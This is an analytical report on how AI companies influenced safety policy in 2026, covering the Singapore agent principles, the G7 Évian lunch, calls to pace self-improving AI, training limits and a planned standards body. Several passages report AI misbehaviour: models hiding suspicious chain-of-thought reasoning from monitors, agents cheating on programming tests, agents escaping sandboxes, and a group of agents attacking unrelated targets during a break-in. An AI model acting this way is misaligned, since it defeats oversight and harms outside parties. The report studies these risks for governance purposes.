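### The Singapore meeting and its ten principles

More than 100 people from 13 countries attended the meeting, formally called the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. The contributors included Gabriel Nicholas and Matthew Jagielski of Anthropic, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind and Katherine Lee of OpenAI. Staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei also contributed, as did officials from the EU's AI Office and from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes. Nobody from CAISI is listed as a contributor. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, sat on the 14-member steering committee. Everyone contributed in a personal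 capacity, so the companies have not endorsed the result.

That result is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which came out in July. It is mainly a research agenda, with a short guide for policymakers. On agents, the guide treats concerns about reliability and security as leading obstacles to adoption. It asks for research on:

- sandboxes that contain an agent's mistakes
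- benchmarks that better predict how reliable an agent will be in real use
- defences against prompt injection
- ways to monitor a running agent and intervene
- tests of several agents working together
- systems that identify agents, so that others can trace their actions

Most of these topics also appear in the Forum's March letter to CAISI. Meserole's seat on the committee may be one reason, but researchers and security groups had been working on the same problems for some time, so the overlap is weak evidence of the Forum's influence.

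A companion report on agents goes further, with ten principles for managing their risks. For each of them, Casper and Mindermann set official guidance from places such as China, the EU, Singapore and the US beside examples of what companies already do. Three of the principles show how this works:

| Principle | What it requires | Example from a company |
|---|---|---|
| **Least privilege** | An agent has only the access its current task needs | OpenAI's Codex coding agents start with no network access |
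| **Traceable identity** | Others can verify which agent acted, and for whom | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests |
| **Auditability** | Records allow an investigator to reconstruct what the agent did | Google advises logging inputs, tool calls and results, and securing the logs |

Under the other seven principles, developers and deployers should test an agent before release in proportion to its autonomy, protect it from attackers, and study how groups of agents fail together. They should monitor it while it runs and be able to stop it with a switch it can't disable. People should be able to follow its reasoning and should review its high-stakes actions.

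The companion report is more specific than the Forum's June brief about who should do what. Both divide responsibility among developers, deployers and others, but Casper and Mindermann add that whoever controls the product should isolate the agent from other systems, and that whoever coordinates a group of agents should keep the agents' records consistent. These rules would make it easier to say who was at fault after an accident.

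Companies clearly influenced this text, because it cites their documents by name. It cites Anthropic's argument that a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access, since a compromised agent can use either one to escape the restriction on the other. Comments on agent security that Google and Amazon Web Services sent to CAISI, a US agency, also became evidence in the international report within a few months. Google proposed running agents on hardware that keeps data encrypted even during processing, and Amazon presented its own access-control product as a way to enforce least privilege.

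But these examples show what companies do separately, and they mostly describe how a control should work without showing that it does. Casper and Mindermann treat several sources independently adopting the same practice as a sign of convergence. That sign is weaker when staff from some of the same companies helped review the text. Casper and Mindermann call the findings exploratory and acknowledge that there is less agreement on agents than on older areas of AI risk.

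The contributors also went beyond the Forum's requests for research and guidance, writing that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms" to adopt good practices. Researchers speaking only for themselves may be freer to agree to such a statement than six companies that have to agree on a letter.

Any effect on official rules is hard to find. The companion report quotes NIST's paper on agent identity, so the influence there ran from the US government to the Singapore text. The October practices on incidents share several of the ten principles, but so does older security guidance. The report may matter more as a common vocabulary, since a company that sells agents in both China and Europe can now see which demands the two markets share.

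### The lunch in Évian

Five days before the Évian lunch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models, citing national security. Anthropic shut them down worldwide without notice, which reminded the other G7 countries how much they depend on American AI. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) describes the lunch as the first G7 working session with the heads of several AI companies. France invited executives from every G7 country and one from India.

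The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic made similar proposals. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing" and analyse risks impartially. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). A source told CNBC that Amodei also proposed cooperation on frontier model access and the chip trade, and wanted to exclude China (PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules*, 2026). A month earlier, staff from the three companies had worked with Chinese developers on the Singapore text.

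Press accounts of the lunch mention no discussion of AI agents and don't show whether the three companies had prepared their proposals together. Hassabis said "everyone's been talking about" a standards body, so the idea predated the lunch.

The lunch produced no binding commitments, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that countries and companies were "coalescing" around a forum for standards. An OpenAI official said Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs talk global standards at G7*. G20 leaders created that board after the 2008 financial crisis, and Carney used to chair it. Its members are public authorities and international bodies, not banks, so a close copy would exclude AI companies from membership.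 The executives may not have intended that.

In their declarations, the G7 leaders agreed on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, which resembles Altman's proposal for testing standards and "impartial analysis". Officials usually negotiate such declarations well before a summit, and the lunch took place on the last day, so if OpenAI influenced the wording, it probably did so earlier. The leaders also asked a G7 group of cyber experts to share information about frontier models.

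Before the summit, OpenAI had also called for an international youth safety institute, in *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership*. The leaders adopted a declaration on children's safety online that calls for AI systems suited to the user's age and more uniform rules across countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the declaration without mentioning an institute. It also notes that the leaders' texts left out the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's scheme for companies to report on their own AI practices, although the G7 had updated its reporting framework in May.

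The standards forum stayed on the agenda after the summit. French President Emmanuel Macron said that the G7 would create a platform for democracies "to define standards", with a ministers' meeting planned for September (*West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*, 2026). The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced US models (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

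Two weeks later, Altman repeated the proposal in the Financial Times. This version of the forum would be led by the US and would make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). That condition would give countries a strong reason to follow the standards, since those that rejected them could lose access to the best models. In November, Macron's office published a *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which describes safe and widely available AI as a common responsibility. Its theme is similar to the lunch's, but too general to show that the lunch led to it.

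### What a meeting can change

A meeting can put a subject on the agenda. The Évian lunch brought the idea of a standards forum before a dozen or so heads of government at once. Meetings can also spread vocabulary, such as Mastercard's "know your agent" or the ten principles from Singapore, and create contacts that people may use later. At Évian, Altman met separately with many of the leaders and heard repeatedly that they wanted AI companies as dependable partners. Participants can also change a draft directly. The Singapore organisers sent theirs to everyone who attended and revised it after several rounds of comments.

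These effects are harder to trace than those of a written submission. The Forum's letter to CAISI has an author, a date and a fixed text, so anyone can compare it with what CAISI published later, but the Évian lunch has no public minutes. OpenAI briefed reporters afterwards, but Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that the other companies did not immediately respond to questions. Other accounts rely on anonymous sources. Lehane's remark that the room was coalescing around a forum deserves some caution because the forum was his own chief executive's idea.

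The Singapore report is public, but it doesn't attribute individual passages, so a reader can't tell whether Phuong or Lee rewrote a paragraph or only read it. The organisers could largely solve this by publishing the drafts and comments.

Events that companies host themselves can be harder still to assess, since a private host usually has no duty to publish the guest list or the discussion. ITI's panel was similar in that an industry body chose the speakers, but it took place at a public summit and has a transcript. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016, brings companies together with researchers and campaigners. Two of its staff, Rebecca Finlay and Madhulika Srikumar, contributed to the Singapore report, but that doesn't show what the Partnership's own meetings achieve. To assess those meetings, researchers would need to compare their agendas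 and attendance lists with later texts.

Some contacts between executives and heads of state are becoming permanent. In July, the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include several heads of state and executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline, but it also gives competing companies regular access to governments.

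### Who gets a seat

Critics object that closed meetings favour the people invited. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, describes the companies at Évian as "quasi-diplomatic players", almost on a level with national leaders. This access can matter even if nobody behaves improperly. The executives presented differences between national rules as a central problem, while people who had lost jobs or money because of AI agents might have raised a different problem first.

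Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, thinks governments should accept the companies' offer of common standards, but on different terms. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Wheeler warns that purely technical standards would solve the companies' problem while letting governments look as if they were acting. He wants civil society to help write the standards, governments to oversee the process, and the results to be enforceable. His model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering and which can blacklist countries that ignore its standards. Wheeler also wants standards for how AI companies treat smaller competitors, for example on access to computing power. Google and Meta both donate to Brookings, but this last proposal doesn't seem to favour them.

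Officials' need for technical knowledge is a good reason to consult AI companies, but a weaker reason to consult them behind closed doors. People who defend closed meetings usually say that only the companies have this knowledge. Mayron told the Delhi audience that the US government sometimes lacks expertise in AI, and that CAISI's staff from frontier labs help explain new ideas to other departments. In Singapore, however, company researchers shared what they knew with academics, campaigners and officials from several countries, and the result is public. Secrecy makes sense when a company reports a security flaw that nobody has fixed yet, but it is harder to justify for a proposal about who should write the rules, which Altman published in a newspaper two weeks later.

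## Joint statements and the 2026 calls to slow AI that builds AI

Employees of competing labs also try to influence policy by signing joint public statements. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI research, in case AI agents start doing it faster than people can control. Anthropic and OpenAI have since proposed specific limits, but the large companies disagree about whether a government should be able to stop a model.

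### The 2025 paper on readable reasoning

An earlier joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, dealt with the narrower problem of monitoring a model's reasoning. About 40 researchers, including staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, published it in July 2025. A chain of thought is the text a reasoning model writes for itself while it works on a problem. On a hard task, the model has to use this text as its working memory, so a person or another AI system that reads it may notice a bad plan before the model acts on it. For example, an agent about to cheat on a programming test sometimes writes that it will.

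Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and their co-authors warned that developers could easily lose this advantage. If a developer penalises a model for writing down suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to hide them without changing its behaviour. Training that rewards only correct answers may turn the text into a shorthand that nobody can read, and new designs may let models reason without writing anything. The researchers recommended that developers measure how readable each model's reasoning is, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train or release. For instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if the later one was harder to monitor.

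The paper's recommendations were for developers and other researchers, not governments, and little official policy has followed. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to keep a model's reasoning readable. The EU's code of practice lists chain-of-thought transparency as an example of an emerging safeguard, but the final code came out five days before the paper. The Singapore report on agents includes the principle that people should be able to follow an agent's reasoning. A link is plausible because Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind worked on both the paper and the Singapore report, but that report isn't official policy.

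Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the paper, later signed the much broader statement of July 2026.

### The July 2026 statement

That statement, "Pacing the Frontier", is a few sentences long. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research, and that capabilities may then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They added that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such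 tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

They also didn't describe the tools. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that experts think the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance, with some way to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once. The labs face the same problem as the two companies that each gain by skipping tests, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a prisoner's dilemma.

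A first-day copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signature list (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total later passed 1,300. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement.

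Signers did not have to agree on much, as the comments some of them added show. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in, which is nearly the opposite of the statement's request.

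The statement is better evidence of what researchers worry about than of what their employers want. Meta's chief scientist signed it, but Meta opposes government review of models before release. Anthropic may also have had a larger role in the text than the long list of companies suggests. Its staff made up 47% of the first-day signers, and in research published in June, the company had already argued, according to Nolan's summary, that the world lacked the tools to deliberately pace this acceleration.

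### Why the statement concerns AI agents

The signers worry about research that AI agents would do inside the companies. A lab might ask an agent to make training cheaper. The agent would read earlier results, write code, run an experiment on the lab's computers, study what happened and choose the next experiment. Many copies could do this at once. If they found an improvement, the lab could use it to train a better model, and agents based on that model would do the next round of research. AI researchers call this cycle recursive self-improvement.

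AI already does some of the work of building AI. Willison notes that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its agent Claude Code and that OpenAI used its model Sol to cut the cost of serving its models by 20%. In early September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Agents that build AI raise a different problem from those that manage email or buy sushi. A lab can use them for months without releasing anything, so a rule that applies only at release would miss them. They may also need access to training code and large amounts of computing power, and a mistake or an unwanted goal could pass into the next model. David Krueger, who founded the non-profit Evitable, told Fortune that it would be "insane" to hand such a process over completely to a system that isn't clearly aligned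 with its developers' intentions. The US agencies' October practices would help contain these agents but do not limit how fast the agents improve their successors.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the July statement by calling for an immediate slowdown. Amodei used "pacing" to mean continuing to train models while giving companies enough time to make each one safe and letting outsiders confirm that they had done so.

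Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet. This is a forecast, and the actual break-in did little economic damage.

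The Future of Life Institute had already asked for a pause in 2023, but Amodei thought it made little sense then. He said the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone effectively, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous ones. Current models do show such behaviour, and Amodei thought even one or two extra years of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

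The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Amodei accepted that antitrust law makes some of this difficult without government support.
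3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China, despite the difficulty of verifying it.

Sam Altman replied within days that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but that pacing did not mean stopping (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman*). Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also responded favourably. Musk's July remark about "a good starting point" was praise for Hassabis's proposal for an industry standards body, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, so it is weaker evidence that he supports pacing.

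The two companies that later described an actual delay had each acted alone. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September. They named no outside verifier (The Rupture Brief, 2026, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*). On the same day, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Neither company can be sure that the other will delay again.

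### A waiting period between models

Amodei made the disclosure in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a proposed federal law. Labs would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and let the government block dangerous models.

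The speed limit, the most specific part of the proposal, would bar a lab for perhaps 60 to 90 days from using a significantly more capable new model to improve the abilities of future models. A government agency could extend the period. In the meantime, the lab could still sell the model and presumably use it for safety research.

Such a wait delays the lab's next model. Suppose that the next model takes 120 days of research with the old model's help, but only half as long with the new model's help. Without a wait, the lab finishes in 60 days. With a 60-day wait, it does half the research at the old speed in 60 days and the other half in 30, so it finishes in 90 days, 30 days later. In general, if research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of *W* days delays the next model by *W*(1 − 1/*s*) days, provided the lab doesn't finish during the wait. The delay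 therefore grows as models get better at research, and it recurs with every generation.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect with a much more detailed model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these median estimates are very uncertain. They also rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's rule would cover only "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab could try to avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

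Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait itself. In Lifland's model, that wait would delay automated research by about two weeks if the company keeps to it throughout. The six-week postponement of training would delay it by only two or three days, though that is probably a slight underestimate. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and Amodei can both be right, because a six-week postponement may lose a company customers without delaying dangerous AI much.

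Olle Häggström finds the 14-day wait almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85 and ought to stop. If the most dangerous stage takes six more generations of Claude, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits add up to 84 days at most. Lifland is more positive, because even a short wait gives a lab practice in using the time.

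### A common limit on training

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different limit, under which labs would agree not to train models beyond a certain level until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his example of such a milestone, a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Pachocki expects those monitors to get worse, much as he and his co-authors warned in 2025.

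The level would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, before its later training. A perplexity of 2 means predicting the next token is, on average, as uncertain as choosing between two equally likely ones. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. On private computer code, this figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, which would be a perplexity of about 2.

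A limit on perplexity is attractive because a lab can measure perplexity without knowing which dangerous ability will appear next. But labs cannot yet compare their scores, because each uses its own private code and divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a certain word a probability of one in four. If the first treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 4, but if the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, even though both models predict the word equally well. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on perplexity per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit.

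Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's own scores on 4 December and raised a more serious problem. Labs also improve models through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan showed that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same score, about 0.904, but Anthropic's internal capability index put GPT-4o at 127 and o1 at 142.5. Limiting only the first stage of training would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned "may be a more dangerous path". Pachocki had allowed for "other measurements" besides perplexity, so the objection applies more to the design of a common limit than to the idea of one.

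### Who could stop a model

The companies disagree more about what should happen if a lab wants to go ahead and others think it shouldn't. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy documents of five developers. The table adds what Amodei proposed on 30 November.

| Company | Who could stop a release | Who could stop a training run |
|---|---|---|
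| **Anthropic** | A new federal agency, if the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe | The government, if the risk to the public is unacceptable |
| **Microsoft** (2023 proposal) | A new regulator that licenses models | The same regulator, through licences for data centres |
| **Google** | Nobody at their discretion; the developer certifies its own model to an industry-funded body under government supervision | No one named |
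| **OpenAI** | Unclear; CAISI would be the main tester, but the company doesn't say whether it could halt a release | No one in government; Pachocki suggests a limit agreed by the industry |
| **Meta** | Nobody; the company rejects pre-release review | Nobody; the government would see partly trained models and work with company staff |

Microsoft's proposal looks strict, but it dates from 2023, when licensing frontier models was a more distant prospect. OpenAI's position is the hardest to interpret. In September it asked Congress to require "evaluation gates" before a model is deployed (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The term suggests that someone could block deployment, but the company's policy agenda does not specify who.

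Meta would let officials see a model during training, earlier than they would in a pre-release review. They could then prepare for a dangerous ability, but they couldn't make Meta delay the release. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month".

Amodei's proposal gives the government the most power over internal work, and relies heavily on the judgement of the agency that holds that power. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but still expects disputes, because nobody can yet measure the risks well enough to settle such disputes.

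### Objections and replies

Two critics had attacked Anthropic's warnings before the pacing plan. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He accused Amodei of believing that AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it, and argued that safe development should happen in the open. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

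Amodei denied ever saying that only Anthropic should build AI. In reply to Sacks, he pointed out that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, which exempts smaller developers from its main duties. The suspicion Huang and Sacks voiced applies to some of the 2026 proposals, although neither was responding to them. The Next Web reports that critics fear a heavy certification process would entrench the biggest labs. The objection is weaker against the waiting period, which would affect only companies that train frontier models and use them to build the next ones.

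Other critics doubt that the companies mean it. A New York Assembly member told Axios in September that tech companies have long said one thing while their lobbyists and trade associations do the opposite. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. No other large lab has endorsed the 60- to 90-day wait, but Terry's description is too sweeping, since on the day of the second essay OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

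The hardest objection to answer is that if American labs slow down and Chinese ones don't, the slowdown may only change who builds the dangerous system. Amodei replies that the US lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that Washington has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and notes that Amodei backs three bills for this purpose, including one on chip security. Lifland thinks the lead is far too short because making advanced AI safe will take many years, and that the US should therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China.

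### What governments have done

No government has yet imposed a limit of this kind. The sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Later that month, Representative Ro Khanna planned a federal bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). His proposal is much stricter than anything the labs have requested.

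The White House has done more about embedded evaluators than about the speed of AI development. Amodei says its September accord recommends that the whole industry take steps similar to Anthropic's. The US and China also agreed that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help the two governments trust each other, but it provides no way to verify that either country has slowed down, so it falls well short of the tools requested in July.

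California has come closest to turning the waiting period into law. On 8 December Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, part of a push for AI "speed limits" that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supports, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe the bill's two main rules in *Analyzing SB 27*. The first would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers could use for research on frontier AI. The second would bar them from using a model to automate that research for a set period after they last changed it, though they could still test it, sell it or use it for safety and security. The rules would apply from April 2027 to companies that have spent more than $1 billion on such research in a year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations.

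The second rule closely resembles Amodei's and appeared eight days after his essay, but that is very little time to draft a bill, and Lifland's group had already written about the same idea, calling it "deployment lags". The group also advised the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 27, so the documented evidence points to the idea reaching the bill through non-profits. Amodei's support for a wait may still help the bill to pass. The cap on computing power is better evidence that the sponsors weren't simply following Anthropic, since Lifland criticises Amodei for preferring to block models at certain capability levels.

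### The cryptography statement

Companies find it easier to act together on a specific flaw than on the speed of AI development. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a statement about one such threat. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) calls it a rare joint statement.

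In the text published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to publish and when. They named no vulnerable algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

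This is a form of coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw privately warns those who can fix it before telling the public. One company can usually patch a flaw in ordinary software, but a weakness in widely used mathematics requires thousands of organisations to replace the algorithm. The public therefore needs an early warning, but too much detail would help attackers while most systems remain exposed. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their switch to the new standards forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

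The secrecy is easier to justify here than at the Évian lunch, but outsiders must rely on the companies and the government to assess the danger. In the statement, the companies also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser to argue that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, a position that suits them both. This is a good reason to look for weaknesses before attackers do, but a much weaker argument against the limits on self-improving AI that both companies had supported days earlier. They did not use it against those limits.

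The effect on official guidance is easier to trace here than in the case of pacing. On 2 December the NSA advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, and the companies confirm that the government was referring to their discoveries. The agency had already set a timetable for that move in 2022, so the discoveries made it more urgent but didn't change its direction. The joint statement came three days after the NSA's advice, so it can't have prompted it. The two companies influenced the government through technical information they had already given it in private.

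## The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been planning an industry body that would set safety standards for the most capable models. They are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. Brokers pay for FINRA and help to govern it, and it can fine them or put them out of business, but a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies at first wanted federal supervision for their body too, but by late September they planned to do without it.

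### Google's two versions

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asked the US government to set up a standards body for frontier AI. He proposed that the industry pay most of the cost, because the body would need first-rate engineers and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

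A model would count as frontier if it scored above certain levels on benchmarks that the body chose and regularly updated. Its developer would submit it for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. In agents, it could also look for attempts to get around safety guardrails and signs of deception. Labs would take part voluntarily at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States. Hassabis expected the labs to help with the early tests. Later the body would write hidden tests of its own, so that labs couldn't train their models to pass them.

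The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the dangers grew. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) mentions this power in its opening sentence.

A month earlier, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) had proposed a milder version, a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO). In the near term, a FARO would rely more on paperwork than on its own tests. Each lab would publish a safety framework, attest to the FARO before each major release that it had followed the framework, and hire a professional auditor to check its compliance once a year. The lab could fix any problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. A lab with an undemanding framework could probably pass every audit, and the public would not see the results. Audits against common technical standards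 would come later.

Google was clearer than Hassabis about legal force. It pointed to existing industry bodies that write binding rules under the "supervision (and ultimate veto) of a government agency", and suggested the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department as the supervisor.

The idea started outside Google. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, published on the website Lawfare, Mark Thomas (2026) recalls proposing a supervised self-regulatory body for AI that April. Google's paper links to a Lawfare article titled as a call for AI companies to regulate each other, which is probably Thomas's proposal. If so, Google's influence came from helping to bring an outsider's idea to Washington rather than from inventing one.

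Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's essay. Axios's *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei all wanted outside scrutiny of models before release and a body that could limit access to dangerous ones.

### From a White House draft to a private plan

The Trump administration had its own reasons for wanting a more orderly system. In June it had used export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models, and OpenAI had made changes at the government's request before releasing another. Both companies called the government's actions excessive. In July, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator. It would report to the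 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan. It was unclear how the regulator would assess models or who would pay for it.

Bloomberg reported the plan three days after Hassabis's essay appeared, so the essay can hardly have prompted it. But Google could have influenced officials before the essay, since its paper had been out since June and Hassabis had called for a US-led standards body at the Évian lunch, which President Trump attended. Outsiders don't have the draft, so they can't compare the texts.

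The administration drafted an executive order, which then stalled. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the order won too little support inside the administration. A Chinese-language summary of reporting by the news site The Information, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), also blames public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards before the government did anything more. On that account, officials influenced the companies' joint work at least as much as the companies influenced officials.

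The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies' discussions began before Amodei's essay of 12 September. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, traces them to Hassabis's essay. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed the contacts on 15 September, saw no need for an antitrust waiver, and compared the work to safety cooperation in the airline industry.

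In the consumers' lawsuit over an alleged slowdown pact, talks about testing standards would be easier to defend than an agreement to delay products. However, Hassabis's version of the body could also have coordinated delays.

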